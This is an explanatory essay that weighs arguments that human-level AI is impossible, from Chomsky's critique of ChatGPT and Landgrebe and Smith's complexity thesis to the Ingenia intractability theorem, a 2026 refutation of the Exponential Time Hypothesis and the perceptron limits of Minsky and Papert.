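On 8 March 2023, Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They wrote that language models differ from human minds in ways that place "significant limitations on what these programs can do", as Fortune (2023) reported that day. As an example that anyone could check, they gave the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They thought a model "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to other people.

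Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that a program relying on analogy "may well" misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means that he ate something or other. The program might treat "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" the same way and take the shorter sentence to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other, when it means that he is too stubborn for others to talk to. On Chomsky's view, people avoid the mistake because they know rules of grammar that "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". "May well" is a forecast, but "cannot be learned" sounds like a claim about what is possible in principle, as does the statement that such systems' predictions will "always be superficial and dubious".

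A forum user called justkevin gave ChatGPT the sentence the same morning. The answer, posted in the MetaFilter discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), was that John "is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions", which is the correct reading. This was one try by one person, and ChatGPT may have picked up the answer from linguists, who had discussed the sentence in print for decades. Models trained since then were probably also trained on the essay and the replies to it, so the sentence is no longer much use as a test. Sentences that are new to the models would be better tests.

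Early results on those were mixed. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) tested models on sentences that look alike but differ in what causes what. In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness causes the crying. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness. In "I was so certain that I was right", neither causes the other. The models often confused the three types and tended to read them all like the first.

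In a harder test, the Berkeley linguist Gašper Beguš and two colleagues gave 120 complex sentences to several versions of ChatGPT and to Meta's Llama 3.1, and told the models to analyse each one and draw a tree diagram of its structure, according to Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley. One sentence, "Eliza wanted her cast out", could be about throwing a woman out or removing a plaster cast. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models can "reflect on how language is organized". *For the First Time, AI Analyzes Language as Well as a Human Expert* (Nadis, 2025) presents the result as a challenge to the 2023 essay's claim that these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax.

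Sceptics also have experimental evidence. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, reports that o3-mini-high, a model OpenAI released in early 2025, failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. It also had trouble with "Escher sentences", which sound fine but make no sense, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". These failures are real, but they come from one small model that is now almost two years old. GPT-2's inability to add three and five was a poor guide to what its successor could do.

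Much of the dispute is about people rather than machines. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that the models undermine strong claims that language is innate. Chomsky replies to this kind of argument that airline pilots also find their way across oceans, but their methods don't explain how birds do it. That is a good defence of his linguistics, but it accepts that a machine can succeed at a task without doing it the way humans do.

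### Two replies on the sceptics' behalf

Defenders of Bender and Koller can say that the leading systems no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller said from the start that their argument didn't cover systems trained on text paired with pictures or on tasks with labelled answers. They also accepted that a model might learn what computer code means from unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, if its developers equipped it to recognise those tests.

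This reply succeeds, and nothing today's systems do can refute the claim about training on form alone. But it limits the claim to systems that developers have moved beyond, so it gives no reason to expect the systems people now worry about to stay weak. Bender and Koller themselves called adding such data "an exciting avenue of research". The reply also can't defend the prediction about arithmetic, because GPT-3 was trained only on text.

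The other reply is that correct output isn't understanding. Bender and Koller gave this reply in advance, about programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a translated sentence. They wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their thesis, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who always gives this reply can keep the in-principle claim whatever machines do, so the claim is no reason to lower Carlsmith's 65%.

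The reply does bear on danger if it means that a system can get the right answers by a shortcut that stops working when conditions change. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 example in which Google's language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, until two researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated. The words BERT had been relying on then no longer indicated the right answer, and its score fell to chance. If all language models were like this, they would be useless for planning anything new. But the experiment showed this only for BERT on one test, and researchers have to check each later model to see whether it takes the same shortcuts.

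## The claim that human intelligence is too complex a system to model

BERT's shortcut worked until two researchers changed the test. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that every machine that learns from data has a similar weakness, because the world people live in never stops changing. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), they argued that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith defended that conclusion again in October 2026. Their argument has five steps:

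1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, a technical property that makes the past a poor guide to what they will do.
3. A machine that learns from data is reliable only if the cases it meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions.
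4. Non-ergodic systems keep producing cases from outside that distribution.
5. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and since computers can only run models, no computer will ever have it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2024), answering their critics, call a system complex if it has at least one of seven properties. These include gaining and losing parts, running on a constant supply of outside energy, and being chaotic, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can predict. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system as long as it stays under control.

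### One gambler and many

A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a coin-tossing game borrowed from Ole Peters, whose published talk *Ergodicity Economics* also opens with it. In each round, heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier across many players is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so their average wealth grows by 5% a round. But anyone who plays for long gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This works out to √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is about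 $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but a player who throws fifty heads and fifty tails ends up with 52 cents.

So an average across people can badly mislead an individual. But someone can learn the game by watching one player for a few hundred rounds and working out both multipliers and the odds. They then know as much about future rounds as anyone can. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the game is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack its recurrent patterns. If so, those systems are hard to learn because they lack such patterns, and calling them non-ergodic doesn't establish that lack.

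### What learning theory allows

*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) gives an even simpler case. A source picks 0 or 1 at random and then repeats that digit forever. The source is non-ergodic because the average across many such sources is ½, while any single source averages 0 or 1. Yet anyone who has seen one digit can predict all the rest. The paper proves a general version of this result for a source that picks one of several learnable processes and sticks to it. A learner that only has to predict the sequence in front of it needs no more data than it would for the separate processes.

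Landgrebe and Smith have a harder case in mind, in which the process itself keeps changing. Learning theory has results about that case too. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) drops the usual assumptions that examples are independent and that their statistics stay constant. Hanneke constructed a learner that keeps adjusting to new inputs after its training ends, and proved that it succeeds on every data process on which any learner of that type can. No learner that stops adjusting after training has this property. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) also drops both assumptions, and connects learning without them to online learning, in which the learner finds out the right answer after each guess.

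These theorems show that a changing distribution is not enough to make learning impossible, but they don't refute Landgrebe and Smith. Hanneke assumed that the right answer to a given question never changes, which is often false in human affairs. Hanneke also argued that no statistical test can reliably establish whether a process is learnable.

There is also a gap between the third step and the conclusion. Training picks a model *f* with a low average error on *n* examples,

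R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from it. If future cases come from a different distribution, a low value of R̂ₙ gives "no guarantee as to future performance", as Landgrebe and Smith correctly say. But having no guarantee of success is different from being certain to fail. Someone who learned to drive in Cologne has no guarantee of driving well in Naples, but most such drivers would manage. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the error must stay above some level, and their argument contains no such result.

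### "Impossible" or "unobtainable"

In the book, they claim impossibility in the strictest sense, for "a priori reasons of mathematics", as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes them. They compare their thesis to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Turing had a proof and they don't. Rapaport separates two claims:

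- **Epistemic Cannot:** no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems.
- **Logical Cannot:** no such method can exist.

Rapaport finds that the book asserts the Logical Cannot but supports it only with the Epistemic Cannot. The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but says that modelling complex systems would take a revolution in mathematics that leaders in the field have ruled out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that this is an appeal to authority. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith compares the revolution to the invention of calculus and adds, "We are not holding our breath," a phrase people use about things they consider very unlikely.

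Landgrebe and Smith's answers to two standard objections also make their claim look weaker than the book's title suggests. One objection is based on the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. They reply that the theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs, whereas life keeps producing inputs outside any such range, and there may be no stable function to learn. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem guarantees successful training, but not a reason to think that training will fail.

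The other objection is that, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a computer could simulate a brain. Besides their point about measurement, Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but it doesn't help their case much, because an exact simulation of a chemist could do chemistry even though it couldn't predict the weather.

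By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were calling the barrier the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". In 2024 they had traced it to human mathematical skills, which they think have biological foundations and extend only to regularities. A limit on human mathematicians need not apply to machines, which have now found proofs that people had missed. Landgrebe and Smith, however, doubt that optimisation algorithms will help. Their claim is therefore a bet on engineering difficulty, because they think the right program could exist but that nobody will ever find it.

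Some evidence supports the bet that human intelligence is too complex to model. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them, but the Astral Codex Ten reviewer noted in 2023 that nobody could model its behaviour. As evidence against the bet, Simon (2023) points to NASA's recent asteroid missions. The equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution, but NASA found approximations good enough to hit one asteroid and bring back samples from another.

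### People live in the same changing world

If nothing that learns from the past can cope with a changing world, people shouldn't be able to either. Simon argues that if coping with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets requires accurate models of them, people don't cope. If it requires only rough and often faulty approximations, computers can make those too, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best tools people have. Simon's longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), gives the example of people who prepare for next month's weather by packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella and hoping for the best.

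Landgrebe and Smith responded that they had never made the argument Simon attacks. They agreed that the argument has a flaw, and suggested that Simon repair it by giving up the idea that the brain is some sort of computer. In their view, intelligence is the ability to respond well to a new situation "without any preparation", and brains have this ability although nobody can model how it works.

But a person facing a new situation has been through a childhood, with a nervous system that evolution shaped in earlier environments. Childhood and evolution are both ways of learning from the past, and they help because new situations are enough like past ones. Landgrebe and Smith cannot consistently reply that brains also do something no program can do, because they accept that a brain's behaviour would be computable if someone had the right model.

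### Building what nobody can model

Their position then depends on the claim that builders need a mathematical model that predicts how the finished machine will behave. Rapaport replies that AI researchers mostly want to match what people can do, by any method that works, and don't need to copy the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Simon similarly argues that a computer can generate a realistic hurricane even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. In the same way, a program could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone.

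Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded a perfect copy. They say that nobody can model even a parrot looking for food in an unfamiliar place, however roughly, so nobody has any idea how to build something that does the same.

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples count against this. They say there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car by friction, yet companies make reliable tyres by testing them. They also discuss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which Landgrebe has called an achievement "at the very apex of human culture". In the same paper he compared the design of its neural network to alchemy, because the developers tried different data and designs until one worked. Evolution also produced brains without a model of them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody can engineer evolution because nobody can model it either, but by Landgrebe's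 account AlphaFold's developers succeeded without a full theory of why their design works.

AlphaFold also provides evidence for their side. Landgrebe reported in 2022 that it did very well on proteins related to known ones and worse on families with no known structure. A system that depends on patterns in its training data should behave this way. The practical question is how much worse such systems get as cases become less familiar, and only experiments can answer it.

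Even if some version of the argument is correct, dangerous machines might still be possible. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers outperform people at many tasks, including Go, and deny only that this is intelligence. When Simon suggested that machines might also beat people at tasks that bring power, Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. That answer concerns motives and doesn't show that machines would be unable to do those tasks. Rapaport remarks that a machine too dull to understand a pun might still "rule the world". The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests a more worrying reading, in which people can build intelligent systems despite their complexity but can't formally guarantee that they are safe because of it.

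### Conversations and contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith's clearest prediction is that no program can reproduce human dialogue. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that this is because no mathematical model of it is possible. In 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, they still held that chatbots "cannot participate in conversations". They reasoned that possible conversations soon outnumber the stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect enough training material. The arithmetic is right, since four remarks would already give 10¹² conversations if each allowed a thousand sensible replies. But this is the same mistake as the one about memorising sums, because a system that has learned general patterns doesn't need to have seen each conversation before.

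Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an essay that judges some current systems to be at "Turing-test level" and in some ways comparable to human experts. The 2019 prediction has failed if it is read as a forecast of what chatbots would be able to say. Landgrebe and Smith can defend it only by arguing that exchanges with chatbots merely appear to be conversations, or that they don't meet people's deeper psychological needs.

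Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in the training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Landgrebe and Smith cite experiments in which commercial models could guess wrong answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. They also cite evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published only the best result.

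Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected many correct fixes. One test required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

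Landgrebe and Smith use the audit as evidence that benchmarks overstate what models can do, but tests that reject correct work make scores too low. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If they were all unsolvable, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had reached 80.9%.

OpenAI's separate finding about contamination does support them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's chain of thought included roughly which software release had introduced it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. When a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar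 models on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith warn that some of the gap is due to the newer benchmark's longer and more difficult tasks.

They also acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that models still have some success on tests designed to resist contamination. They propose to settle the matter with tests that developers keep secret and constantly renew, and predict that machines will be unable to handle text sequences absent from their training material. That prediction has already failed in mathematics, since no training set contained the unit distance proof.

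Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a playground or a political crisis. The distinction is reasonable, but computer networks are engineered systems that also have fixed rules, so their argument gives little reason to think that machines will be bad at hacking, one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list. Persuasion and political strategy do involve complex systems in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. But a machine could be dangerous in those fields without an adequate model of society, because it would only have to do better than its human opponents, who don't have one either.

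## The proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith had no theorem to show that a learner's error must stay high. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They said they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They meant that nobody could get such a system by learning from data in a realistic amount of time, even with perfect data and learning methods that have not been invented yet. They did not claim that such a system cannot exist.

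### Hard problems and conditional proofs

Suppose a host is choosing among 30 possible guests. Each friend makes three requests, such as "invite Ann", "invite Bob" and "leave out Carl", and is satisfied if the host meets at least one. The host wants to know whether any guest list would satisfy every friend, a problem computer scientists call 3-SAT. The host can try every list, but each extra guest doubles the number of lists. A computer that checks a billion lists a second needs about one second for 30 guests, 37 years for 60 and 39 billion years for 90. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more guests in the same time. If the work grew as n³ instead, where n is the number of guests, 90 guests would take less than a thousandth of a second.

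A method is fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, as anyone can check a guest list against the friends' conditions. A problem is *NP-hard*, as 3-SAT is, if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP implies that none exists.

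Proofs of intractability therefore usually show that no fast method exists if P ≠ NP. The standard technique is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could also quickly solve an old problem that researchers already have reason to think is hard. The conclusion is only as certain as the conjecture behind it. As with the frame problem, it also concerns only the worst case, meaning that every fast method fails on some inputs.

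### Dr. Ingenia's problem

To make the task precise, van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many pairs (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D. Here s is a situation, described by a string of up to n bits, and b is something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

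where B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in a given situation, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the algorithm has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such an algorithm every time, only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as n grows, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

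Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in other ways too. Dr. Ingenia's data are free and contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, present or future. The researchers also assumed that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm certainly exists. They allowed that it may run fast, which leaves finding it as the only difficulty.

They then reduced a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to this one. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

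- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to say which. It sounds easy, since the two cases are so far apart, but it follows from a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that the problem is intractable. The reduction is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
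2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, the first case is true. If not, the second is.

M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. Because the procedure uses random samples, the theorem depends on a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, namely that even fast methods that use randomness cannot solve every problem in NP. The theorem is therefore an impossibility claim conditional on that conjecture.

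Van Rooij and colleagues used the theorem mainly to challenge the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They argued that nobody can say a search is bound to succeed without a feasible way of searching, which the theorem rules out. In their view, anything companies build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in loose tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". Building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help either, because if engineers could quickly model language, reasoning and perception separately and then quickly join them together, they would have a fast method for the whole.

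### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary pattern

Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses D in two different senses. The problem description defines D as the distribution of what people do in different situations, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction requires the broader meaning because M has to work on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those need not look like anything a person would do. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those samples.

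If M has to cope with every such distribution, the proof works, but Dr. Ingenia's problem is then the general one of learning any quickly computable pattern from examples, which has nothing in particular to do with people. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some of those patterns are unlearnable. Guerzhoy gives the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input into a string that looks random. A computer can calculate the string easily, but as far as anyone knows, someone who sees only inputs and outputs has no feasible way to predict the next output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains patterns like this, and it has a great deal of structure that a learner can use, such as the rules people follow when they play chess.

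Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to a different task. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so one can replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large and widely used collection. The same steps then "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. They would even rule out learning the trivial task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

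The underlying mistake is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. The theorem shows that for every fast learning method, some distribution exists on which it fails, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a distribution. The party problem is hard in general, but a fast method can solve it if every friend's condition has only two parts. Human behaviour could be an easy case or a hard one, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which.

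The theorem does not set a minimum for the difficulty of a real engineer's task. Van Rooij and colleagues also reasoned that it does, because Dr. Ingenia's task is easier. Her data are certainly cleaner, but her method has to work for every distribution, whereas a real engineer has to learn only from people, so her task could be much harder.

One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour must include patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Including what they write down in the data makes learning easier, while leaving it out makes the task unnatural, like predicting someone's coded messages without the key. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

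A valid proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits pictures. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a design that suits human behaviour equally well, but nobody has proved that they can't.

His objection seems decisive. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can respond to an unlimited range of situations, which is true, but people's responses still depend on those situations in regular ways. If cognition is computation, as they assume, then a child's brain is a computer that does what they call infeasible, since it learns to behave like a person in about twenty years. It starts with a strong inductive bias, which evolution, a physical process, produced over a very long time. Engineers would have to find a bias that works as well,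 and how long that might take is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

The claim about decoys has another problem. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's very low standard of doing slightly better than chance. If a behaviour is a reply of 20 characters, each a letter or a space, there are 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply one time in a hundred would beat chance by an enormous factor. They could answer that the theorem describes what happens as situations get more complex, but then it doesn't specify how complex a situation has to be before learning fails, and it can't show that any particular system is a decoy.

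### The claim in 2026

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest treated the theorem as settled in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and that careful tests or even common sense can unmask the decoys. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij adds that even with astronomical resources, AI systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. The article doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection, although the journal that published the theorem also published his reply in 2026.

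The wording became a little more cautious before publication. In the preprint, AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behaviour reliably, while in the published version they "cannot realistically" do so reliably across domains. According to a footnote in the preprint, however, AI systems may match human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks".

That exception covers much of what makes AI dangerous, since Carlsmith's premise is about doing tasks such as hacking, not about behaving like a person. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is a poor imitation of a human player by the theorem's standard, because it doesn't play the moves a human would.

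### The rise and fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even a repaired proof would depend on an unproved conjecture. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related conjecture that researchers had relied on for 27 years.

P ≠ NP implies only that the work needed for 3-SAT outgrows every fixed power of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, the work would double with every ten extra guests. A still stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each condition has k parts. Under SETH, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no method solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Roughly, as the conditions get longer, no method stays much better than trying every guest list.

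OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false, and SETH fails with it because SETH implies ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm finds out whether a solution exists, and even counts the solutions, in

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where m is the number of conditions and O stands for unspecified constants. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero. A version in Lean proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH.

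Anthropic had also found a refutation of ETH. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read and write. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Van Rooij and Guest would presumably call this model a decoy, but it found an algorithm that could not exist if ETH were true.

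Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali followed with simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They credit the main ideas to themselves, but used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches.

Researchers had valued ETH and SETH because so many other hardness results followed from them. Those results have now lost that support. Fortnow gives these examples:

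- **Clique.** If ETH is true, finding the largest group of people who all know one another, among n people, takes exponential time.
- **Cliques of a fixed size.** If ETH is true, no method for finding k people who all know one another does essentially better than trying every group of k, which takes about n^k steps.
- **Orthogonal vectors.** Given n lists of 0s and 1s, the problem is to find two that never have a 1 in the same place. If SETH is true, and the lists are long enough, no method does much better than comparing every pair, which takes about n² steps.

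Some researchers put the condition in their titles. Anthropic's paper cites *Edit distance cannot be computed in strongly subquadratic time (unless SETH is false)*, by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk, which concerns the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The statement before the brackets, like Fortnow's examples, may still be true, but it now needs a different argument.

ETH lasted so long largely because nobody had found a faster method. The evidence for P ≠ NP is partly of the same kind, so ETH's failure is a reason to doubt P ≠ NP slightly more. The increase should be small because P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim, compatible with many more discoveries.

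The refutation also changes less in practice than it may seem to. The new bound describes behavior as n grows without limit, and the improvement grows extremely slowly. If the constant in the exponent were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the bound for 65,536 guests would be no better than trying every list. The exponent would fall to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ guests. The real constant may differ, but the formula alone is no reason to expect faster software.

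The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for some other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, and subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. These problems would first have to be translated into 3-SAT, which creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears. The best methods still take roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem and 2^(n/2) for subset sum, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity.

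P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than every fixed power of n. The algorithm also doesn't refute the conjecture behind the Ingenia theorem, because that conjecture is much weaker than ETH. Van Rooij and colleagues need a stronger assumption than that conjecture to claim that the resources required are "astronomical", because running time can outgrow every power of n and still grow far more slowly than 2^n. But an assumption much weaker than ETH would be enough, and the new algorithm doesn't come close to refuting it. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not make their theorem a proof about human-like AI, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

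## Proved limits of particular designs, from perceptrons to transformers

Van Rooij and colleagues wanted a theorem about every possible way of learning from data. Theorems about a single design are much easier to prove, and some of the best-known ones in AI are certainly correct. Sceptics used them first against the simple neural networks of the 1960s and more recently against language models.

### One threshold unit and exclusive-or

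In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to sort its inputs into two classes. It decides with a *threshold unit*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a network cannot learn some simple patterns, because no weights produce them.

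The standard example is *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could compute it. Then four things would have to be true:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last inequality, so no such weights exist.

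A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the "both" signal from the "at least one" signal and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. Inputs 1 and 0 give 1 − 0 = 1, so the network outputs 1. Inputs 1 and 1 give 1 − 1 = 0, so it outputs 0.

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered perceptrons with more than two inputs. These perceptrons could first pass a picture through fixed detectors, each receiving some of its points. The two proved, for example, that such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector receives every point.

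Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers would remove such limits, but nobody had a good way to train the inner layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractive features would carry over to networks with many layers, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams overturned it by popularising backpropagation, a method that works out how much each inner weight contributed to an error. Their networks learned to solve several problems, including exclusive-or.

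*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, complicates the popular story that the book killed funding for neural networks for more than a decade. Researchers had been stuck for years on how to train several layers, and some leading groups had moved on to other work before the book came out. On this account, the book helped settle a contest that neural networks were already losing, and many readers took its theorems to prove more than they did. The guess about deeper networks was an engineering bet that seemed right for about seventeen years.

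### Why one pass through a transformer is shallow

Modern networks have many layers, but the number is still fixed. To choose each token, a transformer passes the text so far through its layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously gather information from other positions. A longer text gives each layer more work to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that can happen one after another stays the same.

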